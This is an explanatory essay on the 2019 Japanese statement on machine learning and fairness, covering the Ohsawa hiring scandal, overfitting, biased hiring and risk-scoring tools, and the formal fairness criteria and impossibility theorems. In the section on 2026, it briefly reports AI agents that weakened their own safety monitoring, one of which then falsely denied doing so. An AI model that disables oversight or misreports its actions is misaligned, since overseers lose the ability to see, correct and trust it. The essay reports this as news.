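# The 2019 Japanese Statement on Machine Learning and Fairness

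## Who issued the statement and what prompted it

The *Statement on Machine Learning and Fairness* is a short joint declaration by three groups of Japanese computer scientists, dated 10 December 2019. The groups state that machine learning is nothing more than a tool that assists human decisions, and that researchers are working to make that tool serve fairness. Machine learning here means techniques that derive a predictive rule from past examples instead of having a programmer write it. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) posted an English version on 14 December. A later event report by Arisa Ema for JSAI dates the statement to 9 December, but both language versions are headed 10 December.

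JSAI's Ethics Committee deals with how AI researchers ought to behave and what they owe the public. The other two groups are technical. The Machine Learning Systems Engineering group, part of the Japan Society for Software Science and Technology, studies how to build dependable software around components that learn from data. Its head, Fuyuki Ishikawa, described the developer's question as "Are we creating the right things?" The Information-Based Induction Sciences and Machine Learning group, part of the Institute of Electronics, Information and Communication Engineers (IEICE), is the most mathematical of the three. It studies how to infer a general rule from limited data and how far to trust the result. All three are scholarly bodies with no power over employers, and the statement is not binding.

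### Machine learning, overfitting and the choice of words

Suppose a company has records of 40 past employees, listing each person's degree, previous job and home town, and whether the person did well. With machine learning, a program searches the records for the combination of details that best separates the good performers from the rest, and the company applies that combination to new applicants instead of a rule written by a manager. In the opening slides of a public symposium on 9 January 2020, *機械学習と公平性* (2020) ("Machine learning and fairness"), the three issuers defined machine learning as predicting the future by imitating past examples. They concluded that skewed examples give skewed predictions and that the technique cannot predict rare events for which it has no example to imitate.

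Suppose that three of the 40 employees came from one small town and all three happened to do badly. A flexible enough program will treat the town as a warning sign. Its rule will fit the old records perfectly, but it will mark down the next applicant from that town for no good reason. This is overfitting, in which a model fits the peculiarities of its training data so closely that it predicts new cases badly. Engineers check for it by testing the model on records they kept out of the training data. If the rule is right about all 40 employees in the training data but only 11 of 20 others, much of what the program learned was coincidence. The usual Japanese word for overfitting is *kagakushū*, literally "overlearning", and the English-language press used the literal translation. Researchers still study the problem. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) considers it an unsolved question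 why large neural networks avoid overfitting in experiments when conventional theory predicts the opposite.

The issuers explained in a footnote to the title why they wrote "machine learning" instead of "artificial intelligence". They wanted to discuss existing technology, and although people call machine-learning systems AI, the term can also refer to a future technology that nobody has invented and perhaps nobody will. The footnote to the Japanese original, *機械学習と公平性に関する声明* (2019), gives the reason more simply, as making the subject of the discussion clear. The issuers' slides list four things that people call AI: expert systems that run on hand-written rules of thumb, automatic machines such as self-driving cars, systems that use machine learning, and an imaginary machine with human traits. The issuers wrote that no meaningful discussion is possible without a narrower focus. Takahira Yamaguchi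 of Keio University had made a similar complaint that autumn to a magazine for personnel managers. He counted 150 to 200 separate technologies that go into "AI", as Irikura (2019) reported in *人事のAI原則* ("AI principles for personnel management").

The wording had practical importance in December 2019 because a researcher in Tokyo had just blamed "AI" for something he had written himself.

### The Ohsawa case

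In April 2019, Shohei Ohsawa, aged 31, became a part-time, fixed-term specially appointed associate professor in the University of Tokyo's Interfaculty Initiative in Information Studies. He also ran an AI company, Daisy. On 20 November 2019, according to Unseen Japan's *University of Tokyo Professor Criticized for Anti-Chinese Tweets*, he wrote on Twitter that Daisy did not hire Chinese people. When someone asked what he would do if a Chinese national applied, he replied that he would not even interview the person. An opinion piece in Asia Times (2019) quotes his reason that day, that Chinese workers "do not perform" and so are of no use to a for-profit company. He wrote in another post, quoted by The Japan Times, that low performers "deserve to be discriminated against in the context of capitalism", and he did not mention an algorithm in any of these posts.

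On Sunday 24 November, the faculty's dean, Noboru Koshizuka, published its first response, *A message about inappropriate writings by a part-time project faculty of III/GSII* (2019). He did not name anyone. He apologised to people the posts had made uncomfortable and cited the university charter's guarantee against discrimination, including by nationality. He also wrote that the posts had "nothing to do with the activities" of the faculty. Xiaochen Su, who wrote the Asia Times piece, objected that the university had mentioned no possible penalty and was in effect permitting its staff to make such remarks.

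On 26 November, Koshizuka wrote to all the graduate school's students, this time naming Ohsawa and calling the posts discriminatory. He told them he had repeatedly asked Ohsawa to delete the posts, without success. On 28 November, he made the letter public as *A message for students about inappropriate writings by a part-time project faculty* (2019) and conceded that his first message had not fully expressed his determination to fight discrimination. The same day, he announced a formal inquiry in *Establishment of the Investigative Committee about Inappropriate Writings* (2019).

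Unseen Japan reported that Monex Group, Aucfan and Daico withdrew their funding from an AI course that Ohsawa taught, and that the Swiss data platform Streamr ended its partnership with Daisy.

Ohsawa then posted an apology that brought machine learning into the affair. He blamed Daisy's hiring policy on "'overlearning' by AI" that had fitted itself too closely to a small amount of data, in The Japan Times's translation. The newspaper did not date the post, but Unseen Japan dated his series of apologies to 30 November. This is consistent with the issuers' slides, in which the three groups placed an explanation of this kind in November 2019. The apology was poorly received, and one Twitter user compared it to politicians blaming their secretaries.

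The three groups issued their statement ten days later, while the inquiry was still open. On 12 December Ohsawa posted again, mocking the faculty's English-language programme on Asia and writing of the "urgent cleansing" of certain ideas. In *A message for students of III/GSII about tweets by Project Associate Professor* (2019), Koshizuka called this "utterly unacceptable".

The university dismissed Ohsawa on 15 January 2020, announcing that he had "grossly damaged the honor and reputation" of the institution. The phrase is close to one of the grounds for discipline in its work rules, the *東京大学教職員就業規則* (2004). Disciplinary dismissal is the last of the six penalties in those rules and takes effect without notice. The university's reasons besides the hiring posts included his allegation that anti-Japanese forces controlled the Asia programme, according to the South China Morning Post's *In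 Japan, University of Tokyo fires AI professor*. Ohsawa called the dismissal "unfair" on Twitter and accused the university of caring too little about AI development in Japan and putting Asian diversity first.

Koshizuka put part of the blame on his own faculty. In *Regarding Disciplinary Dismissal of Project Associate Professor Shohei Osawa* (2020), he cited its "inadequate response and negligence" and promised to abolish the endowment behind Ohsawa's post by the end of the academic year and to review how the faculty hired. He did not address the claim about AI in any of these messages. The university dismissed Ohsawa over what he had published, so its inquiry did not need to settle whether overfitting could excuse a hiring policy, which was a question for computer scientists.

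### The evidence for a connection

The statement does not mention Ohsawa, Daisy or the University of Tokyo. As grounds for concern, the issuers cited an October 2018 news report on Amazon's recruiting software and *Weapons of Math Destruction*, Cathy O'Neil's 2016 book on the social harm that statistical models can do.

The connection comes out in the slides from the symposium. Under the heading "course of the discussion", the issuers set out five dated entries:

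- March 2016: Microsoft shuts down its chatbot Tay after the program produces inappropriate remarks.
- October 2018: Amazon gives up machine learning in recruitment after women lose out.
- November 2019: a certain "AI researcher" claims that machine learning caused his own discriminatory remarks.
- 10 December: the three groups publish the statement.
- 9 January: the symposium.

The issuers themselves put "AI researcher" in quotation marks, apparently to signal distance. They didn't name the man on the slide either, but the month, profession, discriminatory remarks and excuse all match Ohsawa's case and no other in the record.

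The timing also supports this explanation. By December 2019 Tay was more than three years old and the Amazon report fourteen months old, so neither explains why a joint statement came out that week. The content fits too, since "machine learning is nothing more than a tool" directly answers someone who has blamed the tool. According to Ema's report for JSAI, the Ethics Committee's chair, Hideaki Takeda, spoke at the symposium of the need to eliminate misunderstandings about machine learning. Hiroshi Maruyama of the Tokyo AI company Preferred Networks, who presented the statement's background that evening, had a similar concern. In an essay on the duties of AI researchers, *人工知能研究者として私たちがすべきこと* ("What we should do as AI researchers"), he put describing the technology correctly first, because vague reporting and misunderstanding hide the real dangers.

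The evidence is partly circumstantial, since the slide gives only a sequence and the issuers did not write on it that the November entry caused the December one. Concern about biased hiring software was also growing in Japan before Ohsawa posted anything. Irikura's feature for personnel managers, which went to press that autumn with data as of 20 September, already listed inherited bias among the risks of automated screening. In March 2019, JSAI's journal had published an introduction to fairness in machine learning by Toshihiro Kamishima, which the society made available from the day of the statement. The Ohsawa case therefore very probably explains why the groups spoke when they did, but it explains less well why they chose fairness as their subject, since they were already working on it.

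### What the issuers cited instead

Amazon was a better example for their purpose than Ohsawa because it demonstrably involved a machine-learning system. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that an Amazon team had been building programs since 2014 to score job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained its models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon removed the effect of those terms but could not be sure that the models would not discriminate in other ways, and it disbanded the team by early 2017.

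This differs from overfitting in the small-town example. Male dominance was a broad and real pattern in Amazon's records, and the models reproduced it.

In English, the issuers wrote that Amazon's system "was resulting in decisions" biased against women, which simplifies Dastin's report. His sources told him that recruiters looked at the tool's rankings but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. The Japanese text is a little closer to the facts because it describes the system as auxiliary. The models also often recommended unqualified people, almost at random, which the sources gave as one reason for closing the project.

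The issuers based their second point, that researchers are working towards fairness, partly on three earlier documents. One was the Ethical Guidelines, which JSAI had adopted in 2017 as a moral foundation for its members and a basis for talking with the public. Irikura's magazine called them professional ethics for researchers and developers, which is a fair description because they cover the people who make AI but not a personnel manager who buys it.

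The IEEE, the international engineers' association, published the first full edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2019. According to the English version of the statement, this document "prohibited" the misuse of machine learning. The Japanese original uses a milder verb, closer to "warns against", which better suits a set of recommendations.

The Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, published in March 2019, is the only one of the three from a government. A council of researchers, business people and lawyers drafted it over eight meetings from May 2018. The council's chair, Osamu Sudo, was a professor in the same University of Tokyo faculty that appointed Ohsawa a month after publication. The council started from three basic ideas, human dignity, diversity and sustainability, and derived seven principles from them, one of which covers fairness, accountability and transparency.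 Sudo told Irikura that the basic ideas describe the kind of society to aim for and are more than rules on how to use AI or what to forbid. The statement's issuers picked out diversity and inclusion, and the demand that those who use advanced information technology make fair decisions and answer for the results. In the Japanese version, they added in brackets that some of them had helped draft the principles.

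## Machine learning as a tool, and what that asks of people

The issuers first argue that people decide whether and how to use machine learning. Because the technique predicts the future from past examples, they say, a biased past may yield biased predictions, and anyone who wants a future different from that past has to intervene.

At the symposium, Toshihiro Kamishima of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology described what people have to do in machine learning. In his slides, he gives the user the jobs of choosing what the model predicts and supplying the examples, and he concludes that the computer does nothing autonomously. He also borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who likens machine learning to a horse, something to ride rather than race against.

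The conclusion holds only for people who want change. A company whose records favour men, and whose managers are content with that, could accept every step of the argument and still leave the model unchanged. The issuers address this gap by saying that society determines what is fair and that technology has to respect society's values.

### What the issuers asked for

In the Japanese original, people who want a future "as it ought to be" need to intervene carefully in machine learning, but in the English version they "may need to". A company that read only the English could decide that the advice did not apply to it. The softening seems to be an accident of translation, because both versions use "must" for the duties in the next paragraph. The English is stronger in having people decide "whether and how" to use machine learning, while the Japanese has only how. Refusing to use the tool is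 a real option, and Amazon eventually took it.

The issuers say that researchers like themselves, engineers, users, managers, organisations and society as a whole have a duty to understand exactly how machine learning affects what society regards as fair, to assess the risks, and to agree on countermeasures. The Japanese word for managers, *keieisha*, usually means people who run a business, so the issuers were addressing company heads as well as personnel staff.

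The statement sets no test, threshold or sanction. An employer cannot learn from it how large a gap between men's and women's success rates calls for action, who should measure the gap, or what happens if nobody does. It also assigns every duty to every party, so an engineer and a personnel manager can each cite it to argue that the other should have checked the model. The three scholarly groups behind it could not have imposed penalties on anyone, but they could have said who should do what. In *Utilization of AI Profiling in Talent Evaluation*, Takano, Bain and colleagues (2026) still found that discussion of AI governance often remained abstract outside a few fields such as automated driving and medicine.

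### Testing the overfitting excuse

Ohsawa attributed his company's refusal to hire Chinese people to "overlearning" by AI. This works as an excuse only if a model judged Chinese workers, the model overfitted, its output led to the policy, and these facts shift the blame from Ohsawa to the model.

No public evidence shows that such a model existed. In the apology, as The Japan Times quotes it, Ohsawa named no data set, prediction target or test result. His earlier posts describe his own decisions. He wrote that if an applicant was Chinese, "I will eliminate the applicant in document screening." Daisy was an AI company, and Unseen Japan describes its product as a platform on which users design AI together. Daisy may therefore well have been able to build a hiring model, but this doesn't show that it built one.

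It isn't even clear what the model is supposed to have done, because in the apology AI is blamed for Daisy's hiring policy, while in the issuers' opening slides it is blamed for the discriminatory remarks themselves. If the slides are right, the excuse is weaker still, since a model that scores job applicants does not write posts on Twitter.

Suppose, though, that Daisy had a model. It would quite likely have overfitted, since a small company has few employees to learn from. But a model can penalize applicants for their nationality only if the data include nationality or something that indicates it, such as a name or a university, and a person decides what to include. A person also chose the outcome to predict and how to rate performance. A test on held-back records could have exposed the problem, so either nobody ran one or somebody ignored the result. Finally, a person acted on the output,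 since a scoring model only scores individual applicants and somebody had to adopt the general rule of refusing to interview any Chinese national.

Ohsawa's diagnosis of overfitting also counts against him, because an overfitted model makes unreliable predictions about new people. If he knew about the overfitting on 20 November, he had no reason to follow the model. If he found out later, he had announced a hiring policy based on a model that nobody had properly checked. He deserves less sympathy than a personnel manager who had bought the software from someone else might, because he ran the company and was an AI researcher himself.

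Kamishima adds that overfitting and several other well-known problems of machine learning also arise in people. For example, someone who dismisses a whole country after working with a few disappointing colleagues from it is overfitting. Ohsawa's posts would fit that description even if no machine learning model were involved.

### Three causes of unfair predictions

Kamishima's slides list data bias, sample selection bias and inductive bias as three causes of unfairness in machine learning.

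Data bias means that outcomes or other details in the training data are skewed because the people who produced the data were prejudiced or because it was collected badly. If people have labelled apples as "not an apple", the model will repeat the mistake on real apples. Kamishima's main example is Sweeney's *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013). Sweeney searched for 2,184 full names on google.com and reuters.com in the autumn of 2012, using first names that Americans associate with black people, such as Darnell, or with white people, such as Jill. She compared the names with photographs of the people she could find online. The names predicted race correctly for 88% of those with black-associated names and 96% of those with white-associated ones.

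Sweeney then recorded the advertisements that appeared. Instant Checkmate, a seller of public records, used many texts, some neutral and some containing the word "arrest". On reuters.com, the "arrest" texts made up 60% of its advertisements for black-associated names and 48% for white-associated names. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. On google.com, texts suggesting arrest made up 92% for black-associated names and 80% for white-associated names, although the second figure comes from only 66 advertisements. The pattern did not hold for every name. Searches for people called Dustin, a white-associated name, brought up the "arrest" text 81% of the time.

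According to Kamishima, nobody had arranged this. The system chose its text by surname and had no information about race. It first showed different texts at random, recorded which ones people clicked, and then favoured the text with the most clicks. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 viewers click on "Arrested?" beside a certain surname and 20 click on a neutral text. The system will settle on "Arrested?", and if the viewers' prejudice accounts for the extra ten clicks, it will have learned that prejudice. Sweeney left the cause open and asked whether the advertising technology was exposing racial bias in society. Her searches recorded which advertisements appeared, not who clicked on them, so Kamishima's explanation is plausible but goes beyond her results.

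Sample selection bias arises when the training data do not represent the people the model will judge. A bank knows which of its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have, so a model trained on its borrowers may misjudge other applicants. Suppose the bank used to lend to freelancers only if they had large savings. Nearly all of those freelancers repaid, so the model may treat freelance work as a sign of low risk and approve freelancers with no savings. Kamishima points out that in such cases the predictions are inaccurate as well as unfair. Daisy's announced policy of not interviewing Chinese applicants would have had the same effect on any hiring model, because the company would never have collected the evidence that could prove it wrong.

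Inductive bias comes from the learning method. No data set covers every situation, so a learning program needs some assumption about cases it has not seen. A common one is Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest rule that fits the data reasonably well. Such a rule treats a handful of unusual cases as noise, which usually makes predictions more accurate, but those cases may be people. If ten applicants in a thousand went to school abroad and the simple rule misjudges all ten, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point. Engineers often prevent overfitting, the fault that Ohsawa named, by making the model simpler, which can make this problem worse.

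The issuers argue that a biased past leads to biased predictions, which describes data bias well but covers only part of the problem. A bank whose past lending was fair would still not know whether the people it turned away would have repaid their loans, and the preference for a simple rule comes from the engineer rather than the data. People may therefore need to intervene even when there is no past bias to correct.

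### Does "only a tool" put the blame on users?

Calling a technology "nothing more than a tool" can suggest that it is neutral and that any harm is the fault of whoever used it badly. The statement's wording encourages this reading, since the English text uses the phrase "improper use" three times and never mentions faulty design. In his slides, Kamishima goes further, remarking that success with machine learning depends on the user. However, he uses "user" for the person who picks the prediction target and prepares the data, whom most people would call the developer. The term doesn't cover a nurse who only sees a risk score on a screen.

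A medical case shows why the difference matters. American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a widely used product that affects millions of patients. They found that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The software predicted the cost of care as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for illness. Cost was a poor proxy because black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them at the same level of illness. Correcting the disparity would have raised the proportion of black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital could follow the instructions perfectly and still treat black patients unfairly because the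 unfairness was in the design, as Kamishima says on his slide.

In his other American case, the fault lay in how the tool was used. COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Paul Zilly had agreed to a plea bargain with a one-year sentence. The judge, James Babler, saw Zilly's high score, threw out the bargain and imposed two years. Tim Brennan, who had developed the score, then testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. It was meant to help with decisions about parole and rehabilitation programmes. Babler cut the sentence to a year and a half, which he said he would have given without the score.

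Babler's case also casts doubt on the idea that machine learning merely assists human decisions. Although a human made the decision, the score still added six months until its developer spoke up. In an article on mechanical screening in hiring, Susumu Hirano, a law professor at Chuo University, discusses automation bias, the tendency to trust automated judgements too much. He opens with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly doubted a computer's warning of an American nuclear attack. Petrov is famous partly because he resisted the computer's judgement. If most people in his position would not have done so, keeping a human in charge is a weak safeguard unless that person has the time, knowledge and authority to disagree.

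Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes a study of 4 million applications to 150 employers, all screened by one vendor's software. The software is formally a tool that assists the employer. It marks each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend", and the employer decides. The study found that 26% of black applicants had applied for at least one position where the software recommended their group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most-favoured group, a warning level in American employment law. People who applied for several jobs through the vendor were also more likely to fail in every application than if the decisions had been made independently, a pattern no single employer could have seen in its own records.

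The issuers partly answer this objection by naming researchers and engineers, not only users, among those who must deal with the problem. They also write that machine learning can promote unfairness whether or not anyone intends it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only bad users cause harm. Kamishima's practical advice is more helpful. He recommends treating machine learning like any other industrial product, with suitable design, sufficient testing, and monitoring and correction once it is in use. A ladder is also only a tool, but its maker is still responsible if a rung breaks. He also recommends that developers publish a "model card", a short record of what a model is for and how they trained and tested it. His example is a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs, which includes a warning that the program is unsuitable for detecting emotion. If COMPAS had carried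 a similar warning, Zilly might not have needed to appeal to its developer.

Hiroshi Maruyama answers the objection most directly. In his essay on what AI researchers should do, he tells colleagues that they must not shrug off criticism by saying that every technology has a bright and a dark side and bears no responsibility itself. He says researchers should describe the technology correctly, think hard about the threats it really poses, and face the awkward questions it raises. He also asks whether they have let the public misunderstand "AI" because the confusion brought in customers and research money. Maruyama still regards machines as tools that people program, and for him this is a reason to look at their builders as well as their users. I think a reader of the statement alone could miss that.

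### The claim in 2026

According to the opening slides at the symposium, machine learning, unlike human learning, was not spontaneous and did not discover new concepts or reach other high levels of abstraction. Satoshi Kurihara of Keio University made a similar distinction in *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生* ("The truth about AI threat theories, and the coexistence of people and AI"). A tool-type system carries out its maker's purpose, whereas an autonomous one has goals and chooses its own actions to reach them. He classed the AI of the time as a tool, an extension of the pocket calculator.

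This no longer describes current systems. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through accounts the user has connected, as Fortune (December 2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, which OpenAI (October 2026) described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It is debatable whether a proof counts as a new concept, but nobody can now rule out that these systems are capable of high abstraction. The issuers were describing only the technology of 2019, so their description is now out of date, but these developments don't show that it was wrong at the time.

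The claim that people remain answerable does not depend on describing machine learning as a tool. Employers answer for what their staff do at work, even though staff make their own decisions. People still train an agent, sell it, connect it to a bank account and decide how closely to watch it. Kurihara had already noticed that even simple tools can produce results nobody chose. In a flash crash, one trading program sells because prices have dropped, which pushes prices down further and leads other programs to sell. The market collapses even though each program does what its programmer intended.

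Agents make it harder to say who is responsible for what. ABC News (October 2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The people who gave the instructions had not decided to weaken anything, so "people decide how to use it" is a poor account of what happened. Responsibility falls more heavily on the developer and on whoever gave the agent the access it needed. The issuers' remedy was careful human intervention, but people can intervene only while they can see what the system is doing.

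## Fairness and its competing definitions

Anyone who intervenes in a model has to know what a fair result would look like. In the English text of their second point, the issuers write that they are researching how to "evaluate quantitatively and realize" various aspects of fairness, and that restating people's criteria in machine learning terms makes the concept clearer.

The heading of this part changed in translation. In the Japanese original, the issuers contribute to fairness "through" machine learning, which presents the technology as a means of making society fairer. In the English version, they contribute "by aligning" machine learning, which suggests the more modest job of bringing it into line with values that come from elsewhere.

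The English version also separates the roles more sharply: society determines "what is fair", and researchers express society's criteria as formulas and build systems that meet them. In the Japanese version, what is fair is "not only" a question for science and engineering, which implies that those fields help answer it, and the issuers say they are working on defining fairness as well as discussing it. The Japanese version describes the work more accurately, because people who ask for fair hiring have rarely said whether they mean equal numbers, equal error rates or something else, so whoever writes the formula has to choose.

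At a session of JSAI's annual conference in June 2019, someone asked whether using race might be acceptable in diagnosing disease even if it was not in predicting crime. The speaker replied that the choice of sensitive attribute, meaning a trait whose influence on a decision is legally or socially restricted, depends on the field. The speaker added that the research community sees this choice as more a legal question than a technical one.

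### Why deleting the attribute fails

An employer could delete race or nationality from its data. Kamishima calls this procedural fairness in his symposium slides, and he uses addresses to show why it is not enough. People of one race often live close together. If 90 of every 100 applicants from one district belong to a minority, and past managers rated minority employees badly, a model trained without data on race will still learn to use address as a proxy for it and will mark down mostly the same people as before. Kamishima calls this the red-lining effect, after the American practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

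Deleting the sensitive attribute also makes the problem harder to find and correct. Kamishima (2026), in *Impossibility between Fairness Criteria in Machine Learning*, argues that hiding the attribute can satisfy only the criterion that forbids using it. An employer that also wants equal selection rates would need either data that reveal nothing about race, which is unrealistic when the employer has many details about each applicant, or a model that ignores the data and guesses. All the other common criteria require recording the attribute.

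Privacy rules can hinder this. According to Kamishima, the European Union has resolved the conflict through its AI Act, which permits the use of sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. He is less satisfied with Japan's guidelines for AI businesses, which warn that bias may remain after race and gender are removed because other information can reveal them. He interprets this as a demand for equal outcomes without access to the data needed to produce them. That reading seems harsh, since the note he quotes only warns that deletion is insufficient, which is also his view.

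The speaker at the 2019 session suggested working around the lack of data by predicting the sensitive attribute from another source. Sweeney had done something similar when she used birth records to decide which names suggested which race. An auditor can then test a model without asking every applicant for the attribute, though some of the predictions will be wrong.

### Three criteria and one example

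In the usual notation, S is the sensitive attribute, Y is the true outcome and Ŷ is the model's prediction. Here, S=1 means an applicant is in group A, and S=0 means the applicant is in group B. Y=1 means the applicant is qualified, and Ŷ=1 means the model selects the applicant.

Statistical parity, also called independence, requires the model to select the same proportion of each group:

P(Ŷ=1 | S=1) = P(Ŷ=1 | S=0)

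The formula does not contain Y, so it does not depend on who is qualified. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers it well suited to employment and university admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

Equalised odds requires the model to treat qualified applicants alike in both groups, and unqualified applicants alike in both groups:

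P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, S=1) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, S=0), for y=1 and for y=0

When y=1, the formula compares true-positive rates, the share of qualified people the model selects. When y=0, it compares false-positive rates, the share of unqualified people the model selects.

Predictive parity looks at the matter from the employer's side. A selected applicant should be equally likely to be qualified, whichever group he or she comes from:

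P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, S=1) = P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, S=0)

Suppose that 100 people apply from each group, and that 60 of those in A and 30 of those in B are qualified. The model has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds. It selects 48 qualified and 8 unqualified people from A, and 24 qualified and 14 unqualified people from B. Statistical parity fails because the model selects 56% of applicants from A but only 38% from B. Predictive parity also fails, because 86% of the people selected from A are qualified but only 63% of those from B. A manager who noticed this might start to distrust successful applicants from B, even though the model's error rates are the same for both groups.

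Better predictions would not produce statistical parity. A perfect predictor selects all 60 qualified applicants from A and all 30 from B. The employer can achieve parity by taking 45 from each group, but must then accept at least 15 unqualified applicants from B and reject at least 15 qualified ones from A.

Or the employer could insist on predictive parity. It still selects 24 qualified people from B, but only 4 unqualified ones instead of 14, so 86% of those selected from each group are qualified. As *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out, predictive parity is compatible with equal true-positive rates only if false-positive rates are unequal. Here an unqualified applicant from A has a 20% chance of selection and one from B about 6%.

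| Rule | Selected (A / B) | True-positive rate (A / B) | False-positive rate (A / B) | Qualified among those selected (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | 56 / 38 | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 86% / 63% |
| Perfect prediction | 60 / 30 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Statistical parity, fewest mistakes | 45 / 45 | 75% / 100% | 0% / 21% | 100% / 67% |
| Predictive parity | 56 / 28 | 80% / 80% | 20% / 6% | 86% / 86% |

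All these figures depend on the label "qualified" being accurate, but it may come from biased performance ratings. Suppose that managers had wrongly marked 15 capable people in B as unqualified. Then B has 45 qualified applicants, and the "perfect" predictor that selects 30 of them repeats the managers' mistakes. The employer could take 45 from each group without choosing anyone unqualified. In a 2023 tutorial, Kamishima notes that equalised odds assumes the recorded outcomes are already fair. An employer therefore has a reason to prefer statistical parity if it distrusts its own records, and one of the other two definitions if it trusts them.

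### The impossibility result

The conflict in the example does not come from an unlucky choice of numbers. Take statistical parity and equalised odds first. Write p for a group's base rate, the proportion of its members who are qualified. The share of the group that the model selects is then

false-positive rate + p × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

which gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.56 for A and 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.38 for B. If the two error rates are the same in both groups, the selected shares can match only if the base rates match or if the model selects qualified and unqualified people equally often. In the latter case it is useless.

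Chouldechova found a similar relation for predictive parity. If PPV is the proportion of selected people who are qualified, then in any group

false-positive rate = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × true-positive rate

This comes from counting the selected people in two ways. The ratio of unqualified to qualified people among them is (1−PPV)/PPV by definition, and it can also be calculated from the base rate, p, and the two error rates. If two groups have the same PPV and true-positive rate but different values of p, their false-positive rates must differ. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes one exception besides equal base rates, a model that makes no false positives. A model that picked 30 of the 60 qualified people in A, 15 of the 30 in B and nobody else would satisfy both criteria but miss half the qualified people in each group.

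Chouldechova was trying to explain the dispute over COMPAS, in which the news organisation ProPublica compared error rates and the manufacturer defended the program by citing predictive parity. In the Florida data that both sides used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the program could not have had both equal error rates and predictive parity.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a more general result for models that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions. The first is calibration within groups, which means that in each group, about 70% of people with a score of 0.7 are qualified. The second is that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that unqualified people also have the same average score in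 both groups. All three can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

In the proof, y is the average score of a group's qualified people and x is that of its unqualified people. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate p, so (1−p)x + py = p, which rearranges to (1−p)x = p(1−y). If x and y are the same for both groups, p must also be the same, unless x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions cannot all nearly hold unless the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

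The theorem forbids less than people often think. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that calibrated scores can coexist with equal error rates. Calibration is a property of the scores, whereas error rates belong to the yes-or-no decisions that somebody makes from them. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so a personnel manager who estimates applicants' chances by instinct faces the same limits as a computer.

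The result supports the issuers' claim that mathematics can make fairness clearer. Without it, two parties could keep accusing each other of bias even though both had calculated correctly. But the result does not determine which criterion to adopt. Chouldechova writes that fairness "is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

In a 2023 talk on algorithmic fairness, Yusuke Fukuya of Ritsumeikan University counted some 10 to 20 proposed criteria and reviewed two ways philosophers have responded to the theorem. Some deny that the conflict is real. They borrow John Broome's idea that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, but Broome was writing about individuals, and it is doubtful whether his account applies to groups. Others look for the one correct criterion, but every candidate faces counterexamples. For instance, men reoffend more than women,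 and the gap is wider than the one between races. A risk score will therefore tend to produce more false positives among men, but few people feel that fairness requires equalising false positives between the sexes.

Fukuya suggests separating formal fairness from moral fairness. Failing a formal criterion is then evidence of a possible injustice but not proof of one, and the impossibility of meeting every criterion is less alarming. This approach is sensible, but it relies more on the work that the issuers assigned to society, and a company still has to decide which failures it will tolerate.

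### Are algorithms easier to correct than people?

At the symposium, Kamishima argued that machine learning could improve fairness because a biased algorithm is easier to correct than a biased person. He took the argument from Sendhil Mullainathan's article *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), published four days before the statement. Mullainathan, an economist who helped prove the theorem above, had also helped to study bias in both humans and software.

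The human case is a well-known experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical and customer-service jobs in Boston and Chicago. They usually sent each employer four, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a name that Americans associate with white people and the other a name they associate with black people. Employers called back 9.65% of the "white" applicants and 6.45% of the "black" ones, a difference about as large as the effect of eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate by 2.3 percentage points for white names but by only 0.5 for black names, and the second increase could easily be chance.

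The experiment measured invitations to interview, not job offers or wages, and it covered only jobs advertised in newspapers. Within those limits the evidence is strong, because the names were randomly assigned to the résumés. The experiment also shows that removing race from an application fails with human readers, since employers reacted to the names even though none of the résumés stated the applicant's race.

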